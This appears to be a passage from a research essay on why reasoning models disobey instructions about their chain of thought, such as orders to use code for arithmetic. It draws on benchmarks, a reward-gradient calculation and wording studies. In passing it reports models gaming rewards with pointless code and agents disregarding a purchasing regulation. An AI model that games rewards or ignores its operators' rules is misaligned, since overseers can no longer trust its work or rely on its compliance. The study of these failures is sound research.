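An order to do no arithmetic in text applies to the chain of thought as well as the answer. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, tested six kinds of instruction about how to write the chain of thought:

- use a particular language
- stay under a word limit
- end with a set disclaimer
- use JSON, a format for structured data
- write only in capital letters
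- use no commas

They gave these instructions to six open reasoning models with 300 questions, ranging from grade-school mathematics to graduate-level science. For comparison, they also asked the models to reason in the final response and applied the same instructions there. On average, the models obeyed 57.3% of the time in the response but only 15.6% of the time in the chain of thought. The model that obeyed most often in its chain of thought, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, did so 25.0% of the time, compared with 78.7% in the response.

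Even these low scores include some obedience by chance. All six models scored at least 27% on the language instruction, but English was the required language in 14 of the 52 cases, so a model that always reasoned in English would also have scored 27%. DeepSeek-R1, however, used the right language every time, so at least some instructions could affect its reasoning. No model ever reasoned in JSON or in capitals.

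Models were less obedient on harder problems. Across the five sets of questions, a model's accuracy and its obedience in the chain of thought had an average correlation of 0.78, and the correlation stayed positive after controlling for the length of the reasoning. This estimate is rough because there are only five points per model. The pattern may not carry over to code, since code is often most useful on hard problems.

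Kwon and colleagues then tried to train the missing skill by fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b on 238 examples of its own reasoning, rewritten to obey the instructions. Obedience rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. With another 715 examples, obedience reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%. The smaller set raised obedience to the capital-letters instruction from 0% to 35%, but obedience to the JSON instruction only to 9%.

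The instructions varied from example to example, so the model learned to match the form of its reasoning to the prompt. The gain is evidence that such training can make a model more likely to follow an instruction, although the tests used the same six kinds of instruction as the training. None of the six was an instruction to use code, so the scores don't measure how often a model obeys that instruction.

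Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found in *The First Few Tokens Matter* that instructions about the reasoning make openings that follow them more likely, but that the usual openings still dominate.

### When only the answer earns a reward

A simplified calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much a reward for the final answer alone pushes a model to delegate arithmetic to code.

Suppose a model uses code with probability π. It answers correctly with probability *q* when it uses code and *p* when it works in text. Its average reward is

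J = πq + (1 − π)p.

Suppose also that training adjusts a single number θ, which sets π through the logistic function π = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The gradient, the rate at which the average reward rises with θ, is then

dJ/dθ = π(1 − π)(q − p).

Suppose the model starts with code in 5% of its attempts (π = 0.05) and code gives the right answer 99% of the time (*q* = 0.99).

| Accuracy in text (*p*) | Gradient |
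|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.59 ≈ 0.028 |
| 0.98 | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005 |

Code is the better choice in both cases, but training pushes the model towards it 59 times less strongly when the model is already good at arithmetic. With 16 attempts per problem, as in *ToRL*, such a model would get all 16 right about 73% of the time and learn nothing from them. *ToRL* also divides by the standard deviation, which gives the remaining differences more weight, so the factor of 59 would not apply exactly there.

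The calculation implies that training pushes a model less strongly towards code as its arithmetic in text improves. For the leading models of late 2026, *p* is close to 1 on ordinary sums. If a model sometimes misstates the problem in code, *q* can be lower than *p*, and training then pushes the model back towards doing the arithmetic in text.

This explanation fits the rise in code use when models trained on competition problems that code helped them solve, and it fits the drift away from tools in *ASTER*. It fits GPT-5.5 less well, because that model often called a calculator for products it could work out without one. Something other than accuracy probably supports that habit, perhaps examples of tool use in its training.

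Now add a bonus λ whenever the model uses code as ordered. If every prompt contains the order, the gradient becomes

π(1 − π)(q − p + λ).

With *p* = 0.98 and λ = 0.1, this is about 0.005, or 11 times the gradient without the bonus. But a model that always writes code would receive the full bonus even if it ignored the instruction.

Suppose instead that half the prompts order code, the other half order prose, and obeying either order earns λ. A model that ignores the prompt earns an average bonus of

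λπ/2 + λ(1 − π)/2 = λ/2,

whatever the value of π. The bonus no longer favours code or prose in general, and the model can earn more of it only by responding to the order. In practice, the bonus would also need a test of whether the code does the calculation, since models have collected similar rewards with pointless code.

### "Do not calculate" or "use Python"?

Developers can phrase the same order as a prohibition or as a positive instruction. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied how prohibitions fail in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model had to answer in one word without using the obvious one, for example by naming the capital of France without "Paris". Rana first measured P₀, the probability that the model would give the forbidden word if nothing prohibited it. Over 40,000 responses to 2,500 prompts, the chance of a violation roughly followed

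P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76P₀)).

The model used the forbidden word in 5% of responses where P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44% where P₀ was at least 0.8. Results for individual prompts varied widely around the curve.

Among the prompts with the highest P₀, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 when the model obeyed and 0.19 when it didn't. In 27% of all failures, the prohibition raised the probability, which suggests that naming the forbidden word can prompt the model to use it. The model's attention to the prohibition was about the same whether it obeyed or not, which is evidence against weak attention causing these failures.

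If the habit of calculating in prose behaves like a word with a high P₀, a ban would fail most often in the models most prone to calculating in prose. This is only an analogy, because Rana tested one small model on single words, and arithmetic can take many steps.

Other models obey word bans much more reliably. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models play Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. Gemma 3 4B obeyed all the bans in 91.2% of its descriptions, and gpt-oss-20b did so in 97.4% with reasoning and 72.2% without it. Reasoning may help because it lets the model try out forbidden words before it writes the description. A model can't do the same with arithmetic if the ban covers its chain of thought.

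Positive wording isn't always better. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models for answers of an exact length and worded the requirement in several ways. The table gives results for 11 models.

| Wording | Answers of the right length (%) |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 49.5 |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" | 50.1 |
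| "Do not use more or fewer than N words" | 39.0 |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 28.9 |

The double negative in the second row did not reduce obedience. In another test with nine of the models, a positive sentence that put the number at the end scored 36.7%, close to the 33.8% for the "avoid" version and far below the 54.9% for the standard wording. When the requirement was to answer only in JSON, the "avoid" version did best. Zhan and colleagues therefore reject the idea that negative wording always reduces obedience.

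A prohibition may also fail because it doesn't give the model anything else to do. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), which tests models that role-play users, an instruction that included a default response limited unwanted behaviour better than a bare prohibition. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models followed more than 99% of coding rules that matched their usual habits, and that rules against those habits failed more often. Positive rules also seemed easier to follow than negative ones.

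Those two effects are easy to confuse, because a prohibition usually targets something the model tends to do. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, labels each of its 642 rules separately by logical type and by whether it goes against unprompted behaviour. The same labels would help in a test of instructions to use code. "Write Python for every calculation and report its output" seems safer than "do not calculate", but none of these studies compared the two.

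Vague wording can matter more than negation. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant and told them to keep costs down. A regulation favoured certified suppliers, which charged nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers, ten models always chose one, and the other two did so 96% and 83% of the time. When the prompt neutrally mentioned a regulation covering such purchases, the rate ranged from 100% for Qwen 3.5 Flash to 19% for GLM 4.7 Flash. The neutral version is less clear about what the buyer must do, so some choices of uncertified suppliers were not plain disobedience.

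Phrases such as "if needed" and "complex calculation" similarly let a model decide whether to use code. Mentioning a penalty can also weaken a clear order. When Okamoto and colleagues added a small and unlikely fine to the direct command, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%. Explaining that code is required because models make arithmetic mistakes might likewise encourage a model that is confident in its arithmetic to skip the code, although the study didn't test this.

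### Which explanations the evidence separates

Fu and colleagues also trained models in several ways and measured how well each resulting model followed instructions about the form of its response. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Followed all instructions (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| Fine-tuning on long solutions | 7.9 | 23.1 |
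| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 32.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 10.5 | 28.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with a format bonus | 14.5 | 24.8 |

Fine-tuning reduced obedience without any reward, and reinforcement learning reduced it without any example solutions, so neither imitation nor rewarding only the answers can be the sole cause. The model was not very obedient to begin with, so the differences are small in absolute terms. After reinforcement learning alone, it obeyed on about 23 fewer of the 420 problems.

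The 0.1 bonus in the last row rewarded the model for separating its reasoning from its answer, not for following the instructions in the test. It still restored most of this model's lost obedience, but it did not help two Qwen models specialised in mathematics. The experiment did not test a bonus for following instructions to use code.

Longer reasoning by itself also seems to reduce obedience somewhat. When the team continued reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, obedience rose from 17.1% to 19.0% with a limit of about 1,000 tokens per response, but fell from 17.1% to 14.3% with a limit of about 8,000. Accuracy, which started at 36.1%, fell to 28.7% with the short limit and rose to 39.8% with the long one.

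R1 reasoned in whichever language the prompt required, and QwQ-32B followed many instructions about the form of its response, yet both often resisted using code. Of the possible explanations for disobedience, failure to read the prompt is the one the evidence most strongly contradicts. Vague or negative wording is also unlikely to be the whole explanation for these two models, since all three of the START team's prompts failed.

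A format habit is much harder to separate from the effect of rewarding answers alone, because many reasoning models have trained on long prose solutions and then on rewards for correct answers. A pure habit should produce the same mix of code and prose on easy and hard sums, while a model shaped by the reward should use more code as its in-text arithmetic gets worse. GPT-4o's switch to code for very large numbers fits the reward explanation, and the Qwen3 model that kept writing programs with no interpreter fits the habit explanation. Neither result shows how those models would have responded to an instruction to do the opposite.
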